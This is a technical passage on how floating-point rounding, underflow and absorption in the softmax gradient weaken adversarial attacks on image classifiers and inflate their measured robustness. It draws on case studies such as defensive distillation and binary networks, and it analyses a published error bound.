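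Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with three new attacks that work on the logits, one each for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and the number of changed pixels. All three succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. These attacks search for the smallest change that works, with no fixed budget, so the size of the change matters too. For random target classes, distillation raised the average ℓ2 change only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so distillation may have made that network somewhat harder to fool. The size of the change on MNIST had almost no correlation (−0.05) with distillation temperature, which ranged from 1 to 100. Defensive distillation is now a standard example of gradient masking, and the attack success rates originally reported for it are only of historical interest.

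### The "neural level sets" classifier

A classifier's decision boundary for a class is the set of inputs at which that class's logit ties with the largest other logit. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers by finding points on this boundary and pushing it at least a chosen distance away from each correctly classified training image. The training loss depends on where the boundary lies and which side of it each image is on. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither, so the loss doesn't keep the logits small.

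Atzmon and colleagues reported two very different robust accuracies for their largest CIFAR-10 model, a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. With 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 79.74%, while PGD on the difference between the true class's logit and the largest other logit left 43.17%. They discovered the weakness themselves while revising the paper and added the second attack to all their comparisons. Their model was far ahead of the best ResNet-18 they trained with an established method (53.49%) under cross-entropy PGD, but behind all four ResNet-18 models trained with established methods (46.58% to 51.36%) under the second attack.

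Atzmon and colleagues attributed the weakness to large gradients at the boundary. This is consistent with vanishing gradients elsewhere, because if the difference between two logits rises steeply from zero at the boundary, it can be very large a short distance away, where the images lie. Their method did not have this effect on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks (38.45% and 38.54%).

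Croce and Hein tested the numerical explanation by running 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD on 1,000 test images after dividing the ResNet-18's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. For each divisor, they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero on correctly classified images. With the original logits, nearly every entry was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits alone made PGD much more effective.

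This is the best evidence of underflow in any of the four cases. The attack, the loss formula and the classifier's decisions stayed the same, and the count of zeros shows directly that the original gradient had vanished. It is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the changed weighting of the wrong classes, because Croce and Hein did not repeat the attack on the original logits in double precision. But PGD can't move an image when its gradient is zero, so underflow is enough to explain the original failure.

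Their comparison of step sizes supports the same conclusion. They attacked the full test set with standard PGD at three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and with Auto-PGD. Every attack used the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts. All seven left accuracy at exactly 78.94%. On most other models the results varied with the step size, as expected when an attack's steps change the image. The 2.4 points between 78.94% and the clean accuracy probably come from images that a random start pushed over the boundary or into a region with a usable gradient.

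The full AutoAttack ensemble lowered the model's robust accuracy to 40.22%, about half the 79.74% measured with cross-entropy PGD. Square Attack, the member of the ensemble that uses no gradients, lowered it to 47.99% on its own, so adversarial examples can be found without repairing the gradient. The 79.74% figure is useful only as an example of what cross-entropy PGD can miss.

Vanishing gradients were not the only source of error for the MNIST model from the same paper. Atzmon and colleagues reported 99.23% under cross-entropy PGD and 97.35% under the attack on logit differences. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 90.85%, almost entirely because of Square Attack. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on nearly every other MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, so the last few points of the drop are probably due to gradient attacks being generally difficult on MNIST, not to a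 numerical fault.

### Ordinary networks without a defence

Ordinary training can also produce large logits. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, studied conventionally trained networks with no defence or explicit regularisation. They noticed that many images on which an attack failed had a cross-entropy loss below 10⁻⁸. They then retried the images on which the first attack failed, using a different loss that treats the second most likely class as the target. The table gives some of their robust accuracies, in percent, for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

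| Network and data | Clean accuracy | FGSM | FGSM, then second try | PGD | PGD, then second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-50, TinyImageNet | 57.24 | 19.78 | 3.36 | 2.02 | 0.40 |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 50.32 | 11.32 | 7.44 | 7.94 | 4.10 |
| WRN-28, CIFAR-10 | 91.65 | 21.90 | 11.34 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Small network with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 87.09 | 28.66 | 9.93 | 6.26 | 0.10 |
| WRN-28, SVHN | 95.42 | 49.74 | 45.46 | 4.06 | 3.73 |

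The FGSM scores fell furthest, by more than 16 points for the WRN-50. Part of that drop comes from the corrected attack getting two attempts while the baseline got one. Lee and Chandrakasan gave the PGD baseline extra random starts to match the corrected attack's number of attempts, but they couldn't do this for FGSM because it has no randomness.

Changing the target class also changes the loss, but this has little effect on the attack's direction when the classifier is confident and its second most likely class is well ahead of the third. The exact gradient of the ordinary loss is then close to p₂ ∇(z₂ − z_y), where z₂ and p₂ are the second most likely class's logit and probability. The retargeted loss gives the direction ∇(z₂ − z_y), without the tiny factor p₂, so in exact arithmetic FGSM would take the same step under both losses. The steps differ when several wrong classes have similar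 probabilities.

Lee and Chandrakasan also tried dividing the logits by a constant, using a small CIFAR-10 network. At a budget of 4/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 19.50%. A second try with the logits divided by 10 lowered this to 13.77%, while one aimed at the second most likely class lowered it to 10.79%. At a budget of 8/255, the figures were 14.04%, 3.51% and 3.08%. Division achieved about two-thirds of the reduction that targeting the second most likely class did at the smaller budget, and nearly all of it at the larger one. Dividing by 100 worked slightly worse than dividing by 10. If the only problem were gradients too small to store, the larger divisor should have worked just as well. It probably made the wrong classes' weights so even that the attack no longer concentrated on the easiest class to reach.

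Underflow does not explain most of these failures well. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, the average logit gap was 7.20 for images on which FGSM succeeded and 18.73 for images on which it failed. A gap of 18.73 is far below the float32 underflow threshold of 103, so the softmax weights on the wrong classes were still nonzero. But it is above 16.6, where a standard float32 program computes a loss of zero and drops the true class's term from the gradient, as in the earlier example with a gap of 20. The failures were therefore probably due to absorption, which leaves a nonzero gradient that can point the wrong way. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the failures to limited numerical precision in general, without separating the two mechanisms.

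The comparison of training methods fits this account. Weight decay penalises large weights and so tends to keep logits small. Without it, the second try lowered the small network's FGSM score by 8.71 points and its PGD score by 0.87 points. With it, the drops were 4.48 and 0.19 points. Making the network four times wider raised the drops to 19.48 and 4.51 points.

Such differences can mislead anyone who compares networks. Under an ℓ2 PGD attack with a budget of 1, the widest version of the small network appeared 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest. The difference shrank to 0.41 points once Lee and Chandrakasan corrected the attack for near-zero losses and for operations with no derivative. In another experiment, they removed most of the weights from a large network trained without weight decay. Its robust accuracy seemed to fall by more than 25 points, but under the corrected attacks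 it fell by less than one, because the original network had never been robust. They attribute this discrepancy mainly to near-zero losses.

Nobody had presented these networks as defences, and most already had little robustness under plain PGD. Evaluators used to rank networks by a single attack that takes little compute, but they now normally use AutoAttack, which does not rely on cross-entropy alone. The correction makes little difference for networks trained on adversarial examples. For one such WRN-28 on CIFAR-10, all of Lee and Chandrakasan's corrections together lowered the PGD score only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

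### Networks with binary weights

Quantised networks save memory and time by restricting their weights, and sometimes the outputs of their layers (activations), to very few possible values. In a binary network, each weight is either −1 or +1. The precision of the attack is separate, because an attacker can compute a binary network's gradient in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Earlier researchers had claimed that networks with quantised weights were more robust than floating-point networks. In *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The results at first seemed to confirm the claim. They then repeated the attack with rescaled logits. The table gives the robust accuracies in percent.

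| Network | PGD, 1 random start | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD with rescaled logits, 1 random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, floating-point | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, floating-point | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

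Two checks had already suggested gradient masking. Running PGD for more steps did not make it stronger, and adversarial examples made for a floating-point network fooled the binary networks more often than examples made with the binary networks' own gradients.

Gupta and Ajanthan write the gradient as β(p − y)J, where β is the factor that multiplies the logits, p is the vector of probabilities after scaling, y is a vector with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere, and J is the matrix of logit gradients. The gradient can vanish because p − y is close to zero or because J is badly scaled. Gupta and Ajanthan tried two ways of choosing β. The first sets β so that the average singular value of βJ (a measure of how much the matrix stretches its inputs) is 1, then keeps the true class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. The second searches for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive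 to small changes in the image. The rescaled scores in the table come from the first method, and the second gave almost identical results.

Gupta and Ajanthan describe the underlying problem as poor signal propagation, meaning that the binary weights prevent useful gradients from passing through the network. This explanation is too broad for the ℓ∞ attack. Multiplying J by a positive number does not change the sign of any gradient component, and PGD uses only the signs. In exact arithmetic, rescaling can therefore help only through p − y, so the problem it repairs is in the softmax. Gupta and Ajanthan infer from the attack's success that rescaling made some zero gradient entries nonzero. This is plausible, but a change in the relative weights of the wrong classes could also improve the attack. Their inference is therefore weaker evidence than Croce and Hein's direct count of zeros.

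Binary weights gave no real protection, regardless of exactly what inflated their scores. Rescaled PGD reduced the accuracy of all five CIFAR-10 architectures with binary weights to 0.00%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the accuracy of the binary-weight ResNet-18 to 0.41%.

The effect was also limited to certain designs. Most binary networks for ImageNet keep their first and last layers in floating point and add scaling factors to each layer. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in these networks, and ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. Binary networks trained on adversarial examples kept most of their measured robustness. For one such ResNet-18, rescaling lowered the PGD score only from 41.34% to 40.67%. Multiplying its logits by a fixed 0.1 instead weakened the attack and gave a score of 54.22%, so shrinking logits unnecessarily can also lead to an overestimate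 of robustness.

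## How does rounding distort a gradient that is not zero?

Rounding does the most damage in the softmax, where absorption can delete the part of the gradient that lowers the true class's logit. The attack may then follow the remaining gradient in the wrong direction. Smaller rounding errors arise during backpropagation through the network's layers and when the program adds the step to the stored pixels. These errors are usually too small to affect an attack in float32, but they can matter in 16-bit formats.

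### Absorption in the softmax

The true class's weight, p_y − 1, becomes zero once 1 + exp(−Δ) rounds to 1. This happens when the gap Δ reaches about ln(1/u), which is 16.6 in float32, 7.6 in float16 and 5.5 in bfloat16. The weights of the wrong classes stay nonzero until the gap reaches λ.

PyTorch computes the gradient in a way that allows this to happen. In Gemfury's *PersistentSoftmax.cuh*, a copy of the softmax code from PyTorch 2.0.1 for graphics processors, the forward pass computes the logarithm of each class's probability:

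L_i = z_i − z_max − log Σ_j exp(z_j − z_max).

The backward pass then computes the gradient with respect to logit i as

g_i − exp(L_i) · Σ_j g_j,

where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to L_i. For the cross-entropy loss of one image, g is −1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The formula therefore gives exp(L_y) − 1 for the true class and exp(L_i) for each wrong class. GitCode's *LogSoftmaxGrad*, a documentation page for Huawei's Atlas processors, gives the same formula, so the problem is not peculiar to PyTorch.

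In the earlier two-pixel example with a gap of 20, the logits are 40, 20 and 0, and A is the true class. In float32 the calculation runs as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(z_i − z_max) | 1 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| L_i, with the sum rounded to 1 | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| Computed weight | 0 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Exact weight | −2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

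Without A's term, the gradient points in the direction (+1, +1) instead of (−1, 0), an error of 135 degrees. A sign attack with steps of 0.1 and a budget of 0.35 first moves to (0.6, 0.6), which increases the gap from 20 to 24. It ends at (0.85, 0.85) with a gap of 34. With exact gradients, the same attack would reach an adversarial example at (0.15, 0.85).

The damage is usually milder than this. If one wrong class dominates, the exact gradient points along ∇z₂ − ∇z_y and the computed one along ∇z₂. Their signs differ at a pixel only when changing that pixel moves both logits in the same direction and moves the true class's logit more. If the components of the two logit gradients are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a quarter of the pixels move the wrong way, and a sign step closes the gap between the logits about 71% as fast as it would with the exact gradient.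 If the components have a correlation of 0.5, a third of the pixels move the wrong way and the rate falls to 50%.

An attack with many steps can therefore often recover. Each step narrows the gap somewhat, and once it falls below 16.6, the true class's term returns to the gradient. A one-step attack can't recover this way, which may help explain why near-zero losses inflated FGSM scores more than PGD scores in Lee and Chandrakasan's tests.

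Absorption distorts the gradient before it makes it zero. In float32, the numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the program can represent the true class's weight only in steps of that size. With two classes, the resulting error is at most 0.13% at a gap of 10. At a gap of 15, the program computes a weight of −3.58 × 10⁻⁷ instead of −3.06 × 10⁻⁷, an error of 17%. The computed weight can be almost twice its correct size at gaps just below 16.6, and it is zero at gaps just above 16.6.

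With many classes, the order of addition also matters. If 999 wrong classes all have a gap of 18, each exponential is too small to change a total of 1, but their sum, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, is large enough. A program that starts from 1 and adds the exponentials one by one loses them all. PyTorch's code divides the classes among up to 32 parallel threads and then combines the partial sums, so it loses only a few percent of the exponentials' sum.

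The same code converts float16 logits to float32 before adding the exponentials, so absorption begins at a gap of 16.6 even for a float16 network. The lower threshold of 7.6 applies only to programs that add in float16. The value of λ for float16 is also 16.6, and both figures equal 24 ln 2 because 2⁻²⁴ is both the unit roundoff of float32 and the smallest positive number in float16. At this gap, the float32 gradient loses one term but stays nonzero until the gap reaches about 103, while the whole float16 gradient is about to become zero.

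Combining the softmax and its logarithm in one function does not prevent absorption. A program could keep the true class's term by setting that term's weight to minus the sum of the other weights.

### Backpropagation through the layers

The program computes the gradient backwards from the logits, one layer at a time. Each component of the gradient at a layer is a sum of products, often hundreds or thousands of them. When these products nearly cancel, rounding them can cause a large relative error in the sum. For example, if the products are 1.0004 and −1, a program that rounds each to float16 gets zero instead of 0.0004. Rounding them to float32 would change the sum by at most 0.015%.

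Long sums can also stop growing. If you add ones in float16, the total stops at 2,048, because the next float16 number is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds back down to 2,048. In bfloat16 the total stops at 256. Many processors avoid this by keeping the running total in float32 and rounding only the final result to 16 bits.

Low precision also creates a problem with functions that have no derivative at some points. The most common such function is ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). Its derivative is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, but at exactly zero a programmer has to choose a value. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX use 0. In exact arithmetic the choice almost never matters, because a unit's input is almost never exactly zero. But floating-point sums can take only certain values, including zero. Near 1, float16 numbers are 8,192 times further apart than float32 numbers, so exact zeros should be much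 more common in float16.

Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network on MNIST in float32, with the same initial weights and the same batches of 128 images. One copy used 0 for the derivative of ReLU at zero and the other used 1. The copies stayed identical until step 65, when the input to one hidden unit was exactly zero. The network has 2,128 hidden units, so its ReLUs had processed about 17 million values by then. A single run gives only a rough rate, but it suggests that few attack steps on one image would involve an exact zero in float32.

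Bertoin and colleagues also estimated the share of possible weights for which the choice changed the gradient on at least one batch of training data. The share was 100% at 16 bits, about 10% to 90% at 32 bits, and zero at 64 bits. Because one batch is enough for a set of weights to count, a large share doesn't mean that the choice often changes the gradient. They initially reported that using 0 instead of 1 raised test accuracy on ImageNet by more than 10 points. In an erratum two years later, they reported a considerably smaller effect on learning.

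Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, studied max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a layer. When several values tie for the largest, standard libraries send the whole gradient to the first of them. Boustany compared this rule with one that divides the gradient equally among the tied values. The two rules can differ in two ways:

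- In a patch with the values t, 2t, 3t and 4t, all four tie when t = 0. The derivative with respect to t is then 1 under the standard rule and 2.5 under equal division. Boustany calls such large disagreements bifurcation errors.
- In a patch with four values of 1.4t, both rules should give 1.4, but in float32 they differ by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ because they round different intermediate results. Boustany calls these compensation errors.

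On a small MNIST network in float32, 98.78% of the differences were between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and the other 1.22% were clustered around 10⁻³. On VGG11, a larger network for CIFAR-10, the difference exceeded a threshold for 100% of batches at 16 bits, 46.67% at 32 bits and 0% at 64 bits. Boustany set the 16-bit threshold by a different method, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the others. At realistic settings, the choice of rule did not affect training loss or test accuracy.

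Both experiments measured gradients with respect to the network's weights, whereas an attack needs gradients with respect to the image. The experiments show that 16-bit gradients depend on arbitrary choices at ties and zeros, but they don't show that these choices weaken attacks. When a ReLU's input is exactly zero, either choice of derivative is correct on one side of zero, and the attack's next step will usually move the input away from zero.

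### When does an error change the step?

In an ℓ∞ attack, only the sign of each gradient component matters. If the exact component is g and the computed one is g + e, the sign flips only when e has the opposite sign to g and is larger in size. If e = −g, the computed component is zero and the pixel does not change. An error of 50% in every component would therefore leave the step unchanged. The smallest components are the most likely to flip sign, and they contribute least to the attack.

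In an ℓ2 attack, the step is proportional to the gradient, so almost any error changes it. If the error vector is r times as long as the gradient and r is small, the step turns by at most about r radians. A 1% error can turn it by about half a degree. But the rise in the loss depends on the cosine of that angle, so the error reduces the rise by only about r²/2, or 0.005% for a 1% error.

The following table assumes that the gradient components and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The last column shows the fraction of the step's expected increase in loss that the error removes. These fractions apply to both kinds of attack when the image has many pixels.

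| Size of error relative to gradient | Signs flipped | Rise in loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.00005% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 25% | 29% |

A relative error of 10⁻⁵ would flip about one sign per hundred steps on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. Ordinary rounding of that size should have almost no effect on a single step. Absorption is much more harmful because the term it removes can be as large as the whole gradient.

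### Steps too small to change a pixel

After computing the step, the attack adds it to the image. If the program stores the image in a 16-bit format, a small step can disappear. A pixel stays the same when the step is less than half the distance to the next storable number. That distance depends on how bright the pixel is, and bright pixels need larger steps:

| Pixel value | Smallest effective step, bfloat16 | Smallest effective step, float16 |
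|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.00195 | 0.00024 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00012 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.00049 | 0.00006 |

In float32, the limit for the brightest pixels is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, far below any practical step size.

Steps lost to rounding do not accumulate. Ten steps of 0.001 should move a pixel from 0.7 to 0.71, but in bfloat16 each one rounds away and the pixel never moves. Rounding enlarges a step just above the limit. A step of 0.0025 moves the same pixel by 0.0039, the distance to the next bfloat16 number.

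Ordinary ℓ∞ attacks mostly avoid this problem. A common step of 2/255, or 0.0078, is about twice the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers for bright pixels (those above 0.5). Yu and Xu's main tests use a step that shrinks steadily from twice the budget towards zero over 100 steps. With a budget of 8/255, bright pixels would lose only the last three steps to rounding in bfloat16 and none in float16.

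ℓ2 attacks are more exposed because they spread a step over the whole image. Torchattacks' default ℓ2 step of 0.2, applied to a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each of the 150,528 pixel values by about 0.0005 on average (root mean square). In bfloat16, a change of that size has no effect on any pixel above 0.25. In float16, pixels above 0.5 would miss more than a third of their changes if the gradient components were normally distributed.

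The remedy is to store the image in float32 and convert a copy to 16 bits for the network. Small steps then accumulate in the float32 image until they are large enough to change the 16-bit copy.

### The error curve for two classes

Yu and Xu argue that rounding also weakens attacks at ordinary logit gaps, where underflow can't be the cause. Part of their evidence is a plot of the gradient's relative error in half precision for a two-class classifier. They kept the input fixed and varied only the scaled gap T = cΔ. The error was lowest near T = 1. It rose as T fell towards zero, and also as T increased, reaching 100% at T = λ (about 16.6).

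With two classes, the gradient of the scaled loss is

c · p₂ · ∇(z₂ − z_y),

where p₂ is the wrong class's probability after scaling. Yu and Xu take the gradient's relative error to follow that of c · p₂. They do not state what reference value they used to measure the error.

The standard rounding model predicts the right-hand side of the curve but not the rise at small T. Computing c · p₂ takes an exponential, an addition, a division and a multiplication. If the exponential is correctly rounded, each of these adds a relative error of at most u. Rounding the exponent adds up to about T · p_y · u, because a relative error in T becomes an absolute error in the exponent. The total is therefore at most about

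(4 + T · p_y) · u.

In float16 this bound is 0.20% at T = 0.1, 0.23% at T = 1, 0.44% at T = 5 and about 0.7% at T = 10. Below T = 1 it is nearly flat and falls slightly. Above T = 9.7, exp(−T) is subnormal and loses significant digits, so the possible error rises to about 27% at T = 16 and 100% after underflow.

Yu and colleagues obtain a rise at small T by assuming instead that the gradient's error can be as large as 2⁻¹⁰ in half precision, however small the gradient is. For two classes, c · p₂ is proportional to T/(1 + e^T). Dividing a fixed error by this gives a curve that is lowest near T = 1.3 and about six times higher at T = 0.1. The shape resembles Yu and Xu's description, but the assumption does not fit floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors shrink as the numbers do. The error bound stops shrinking only in the subnormal range, where it is 2⁻²⁵ in float16, not 2⁻¹⁰.

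Subnormal numbers could still cause some of the trouble at small T in float16. For a gap of 5 scaled down to T = 0.1, the factor c · p₂ is 0.0095, so any component of ∇(z₂ − z_y) smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁶ becomes zero. If the program averages the loss over a batch of 128 images, the limit rises to 0.0004. In a half-precision attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Yu and Xu found that the share of zeros in the perturbation followed the same pattern as the relative error. This pattern would fit underflow in individual components at least as well as rounding.

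The curve also can't explain failed attacks by itself. The factor c · p₂ multiplies every component of the gradient, so an error in this factor doesn't change the gradient's signs or normalised direction unless the product underflows.

The rise in relative error at small T also does not carry over to an ordinary attack near the decision boundary, where Yu and Xu suggest that rounding causes failures. In their calculation, T is small because the attacker has multiplied the logits by a small c, which shrinks the gradient. In an ordinary attack, c is always 1, and T is small because the two logits are nearly equal. The weight p₂ is then close to one half, its largest possible value while the classifier is still right. Even if the rounding error had a fixed absolute size, this larger weight would make the relative error smaller near the boundary.

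## How large can the gradient error be in the worst case?

Rounding in the softmax can make the relative error of a cross-entropy gradient reach 100%, but in float32 this requires a logit gap of about 16. At a gap of 5, the error is at most about 0.002%. Yu and colleagues derived the most detailed bound for attacks. It has roughly the right size at large gaps, but both the bound and the scale factor they recommend depend on an assumption about rounding that holds for only one operation in the calculation.

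### Which part of the gradient matters

Number the classes by their logits, so that z₁ is the largest and z₂ the second largest. The attacker multiplies the logits by a constant c, which makes the scaled gap T = cΔ, and p_i is the probability of class i after scaling. While the classifier is still right, the gradient is c Σ_{i≥2} p_i ∇(z_i − z₁). Yu and colleagues regroup this sum into differences between neighbouring logits. With three classes,

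c·p₂ ∇(z₂ − z₁) + c·p₃ ∇(z₃ − z₁) = c(1 − p₁) ∇(z₂ − z₁) + c·p₃ ∇(z₃ − z₂).

An untargeted attack succeeds when z₂ exceeds z₁, so they treat the first term on the right as the one that must be accurate.

They repeat the analysis for targeted attacks and for attacks that have already succeeded, since PGD usually keeps running after its first success. In the table, class j is the class used as the label in the loss, which is the true class in an untargeted attack and the target class in a targeted one. When class j is several places below the top-ranked class, the attack has to change several gaps between neighbouring classes in the ranking, and the table gives the smallest of their coefficients.

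| Situation | Difference the attacker wants to raise | Published coefficient | Correct coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, not yet successful | z₂ − z₁ | c(1 − p₁) | c(1 − p₁) |
| Untargeted, already successful | z₁ − z_j | c·p₁ | c·p₁ |
| Targeted, not yet successful | z_j − z₁ | c(p₁ − p_j) | c·p₁ |
| Targeted, already successful | z₁ − z₂ | c(1 − p₁) | c(1 − p₁) |

Yu and colleagues make an algebra mistake in their coefficient for an unfinished targeted attack. With two classes and class 2 as the target, the attack follows c(1 − p₂) ∇(z₂ − z₁), where 1 − p₂ = p₁. They subtract p_j twice when they regroup the terms and get p₁ − p₂ instead of p₁. When the two classes tie, the published coefficient is zero and the bound is infinite, although the true coefficient is c/2. The mistake does not affect their choice of scale factor, because both versions of the coefficient grow with c.

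The correction reduces the four situations to two. The coefficient is c(1 − p₁) if the class named in the loss has the largest logit, and c·p₁ if it does not.

### The bound and the best scale factor

For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, Yu and colleagues bound the relative error by

ε_max / |c(1 − p₁) ∇(z₂ − z₁)|,

where ε_max is 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²³ or 2⁻⁵² for 16-, 32- or 64-bit numbers. In the other situations they replace c(1 − p₁) with the coefficient from the table. Scaling the logits doesn't change ∇(z₂ − z₁), so they treat that gradient as a constant. The bound is then smallest where the coefficient is largest.

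When the named class leads, increasing c has two opposing effects on c(1 − p₁): the factor c grows, but 1 − p₁ shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of T, which they call t*:

t* = Δ·B(B − 1) / (−S), with B = Σ_i exp(c(z_i − z₁)) and S = Σ_i (z_i − z₁) exp(c(z_i − z₁)).

With two classes, B = 1 + exp(−T) and S = −Δ exp(−T), so the equation simplifies to

t* = 1 + exp(−t*).

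Its solution is about 1.28, whatever the original gap was.

When the named class doesn't lead, c·p₁ has no maximum, because both factors increase with c. Yu and colleagues stop at the point where the exponential for class j would underflow, and they never let T fall below 1:

t* = max{1, λΔ / (z₁ − z_j)}.

In one of their examples, the three largest logits are 4.2, 2.0 and 1.9. If the true class has the logit 1.9, then Δ = 2.2 and z₁ − z_j = 2.3, so t* is 15.9 in float16, 98.8 in float32 and 712 in float64. If the true class has the second-largest logit, t* is λ.

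A program needs this cap only if it computes the softmax and its logarithm in separate steps, because a combined function still gives a full-size gradient after p_j underflows. The minimum of 1 for T can also override the cap. In float16, with Δ = 0.1 and z₁ − z_j = 2, the cap is 0.83, but the minimum raises T to 1. The scaled distance from the leader to class j is then 20, which exceeds the threshold of 16.6 that the cap was meant to enforce.

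Yu and colleagues build an attack loss on t*, which they recompute at every step of the attack.

### A worked example with ten classes

Yu and colleagues' main illustration uses ten logits: 3.8, 3.6, 2.5, 1.7, 0.8, 0.4, −0.9, −1.3, −1.5 and −2.1. The true class has the logit 3.8, so the gap is 0.2. The equation for t* gives 1.27, almost the same as with two classes, because after scaling, the third logit is more than 8 below the first and contributes very little.

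The next table gives the coefficient and the bound for a component of ∇(z₂ − z₁) equal to 1. An ordinary attack has c = 1, so its T is 0.2.

| Scaled gap T | c(1 − p₁) | Bound, float16 | Bound, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary attack) | 0.569 | 0.172% | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 1.349 | 0.072% | 8.84 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.27 (t*) | 1.393 | 0.070% | 8.56 × 10⁻⁸ |

Using t* lowers the bound by only about 3% compared with T = 1 and by 59% compared with the ordinary attack, though the ordinary attack's bound is already tiny in float32. If the component of ∇(z₂ − z₁) is 0.001 instead of 1, every bound is 1,000 times larger, which makes the ordinary attack's bound 0.02% in float32 and 172% in float16.

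As in the earlier tests with divided logits, scaling also changes the direction of the exact gradient. In the ordinary attack, the coefficient of ∇(z₃ − z₂) is 38% as large as that of ∇(z₂ − z₁). At t* it is 0.09% as large, so the gradient depends almost entirely on the top two classes.

### Solving for t*

The formula for t* has to be solved as an equation, because B and S depend on c and therefore on T. In the ten-class example, evaluating the right-hand side at the original logits gives 0.53, which is far from the solution. Substituting each result back in gives 1.20, 1.29 and then 1.27, so a few repetitions are enough in this case.

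Yu and colleagues argue that the coefficient has a single peak. They define h(T) = B² − B + cS, which has the same sign as the slope of the coefficient, and describe it as linear with a negative slope. It isn't linear, for the same reason that the formula for t* is implicit. With two classes,

h(T) = exp(−T) · (1 + exp(−T) − T).

This function crosses zero at 1.28, reaches its lowest point near 2.22 and then rises back towards zero. It still crosses zero only once, so the conclusion holds for two classes.

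With many classes, the equation for t* can have more than one solution. For example, if there are 1,000 classes, with the second logit Δ below the first and the other 998 all 20Δ below the first, the solutions are about 0.29, 0.46 and 1.28. The coefficient peaks at 0.29 and 1.28 and has a local minimum at 0.46. The peak at 1.28 is higher, but a program that solves the equation by searching from a small T would stop at 0.29.

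If the 998 classes are 10Δ below the first instead, the only peak is at about 0.57. The bound there is 36% lower than at T = 1, so the gain from t* can be larger than in the ten-class example. The 998 unlikely classes together account for most of 1 − p₁ there, and the coefficient of ∇(z₂ − z₁) includes their probabilities.

Precision does not move any of these peaks. The number format enters the bound only through ε_max, so changing from 16 to 32 bits divides the whole curve by 8,192 without moving its lowest point. Only the version of t* that contains λ differs between formats.

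### Is the error absolute or relative?

Yu and colleagues describe the fixed numerator ε_max as a conservative choice that avoids having to know the actual rounding error. But rounding errors scale with the size of the number being rounded, so a fixed value overstates the error of small gradients and understates that of large ones.

The bound can change even when the gradient's accuracy does not. If the attacker multiplies the loss by 1,024, every coefficient becomes 1,024 times larger, so the bound becomes 1,024 times smaller. But in binary arithmetic, multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent. Unless something overflows or underflows, every rounding error also becomes exactly 1,024 times larger, so the computed gradient is as accurate as before and a sign attack takes the same step.

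Outside the subnormal range, an absolute error of fixed size can arise only where the calculation contains a number of fixed size. Here that number is the 1 in p_y − 1, the weight on the true class. When the classifier is confident, p_y is close to 1 and carries an error of about u however small the difference is. The relative error of the weight is therefore about

u / (1 − p₁).

This closely resembles the published bound and explains why that bound works at large gaps. With two classes, an unscaled attack and a logit gradient of 1, the published bound reaches 100% at a gap of 6.9 in float16, 15.9 in float32 and 36.0 in float64. Absorption removes the true class's term completely at gaps of 7.6, 16.6 and 36.7. These gaps are larger by ln 2 because ε_max is twice the unit roundoff.

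The table below compares the published bound with the errors of the two softmax weights in float32, again for two classes. The last column uses the rounding bound of about (4 + T·p_y)u from the previous section.

| Gap Δ | Published bound | Error of p_y − 1 | Error of p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0018% | about 0.0009% | 0.00005% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 0.13% | 0.00008% |
| 15 | 39% | 19% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | above 100% | 100% | 0.0001% |

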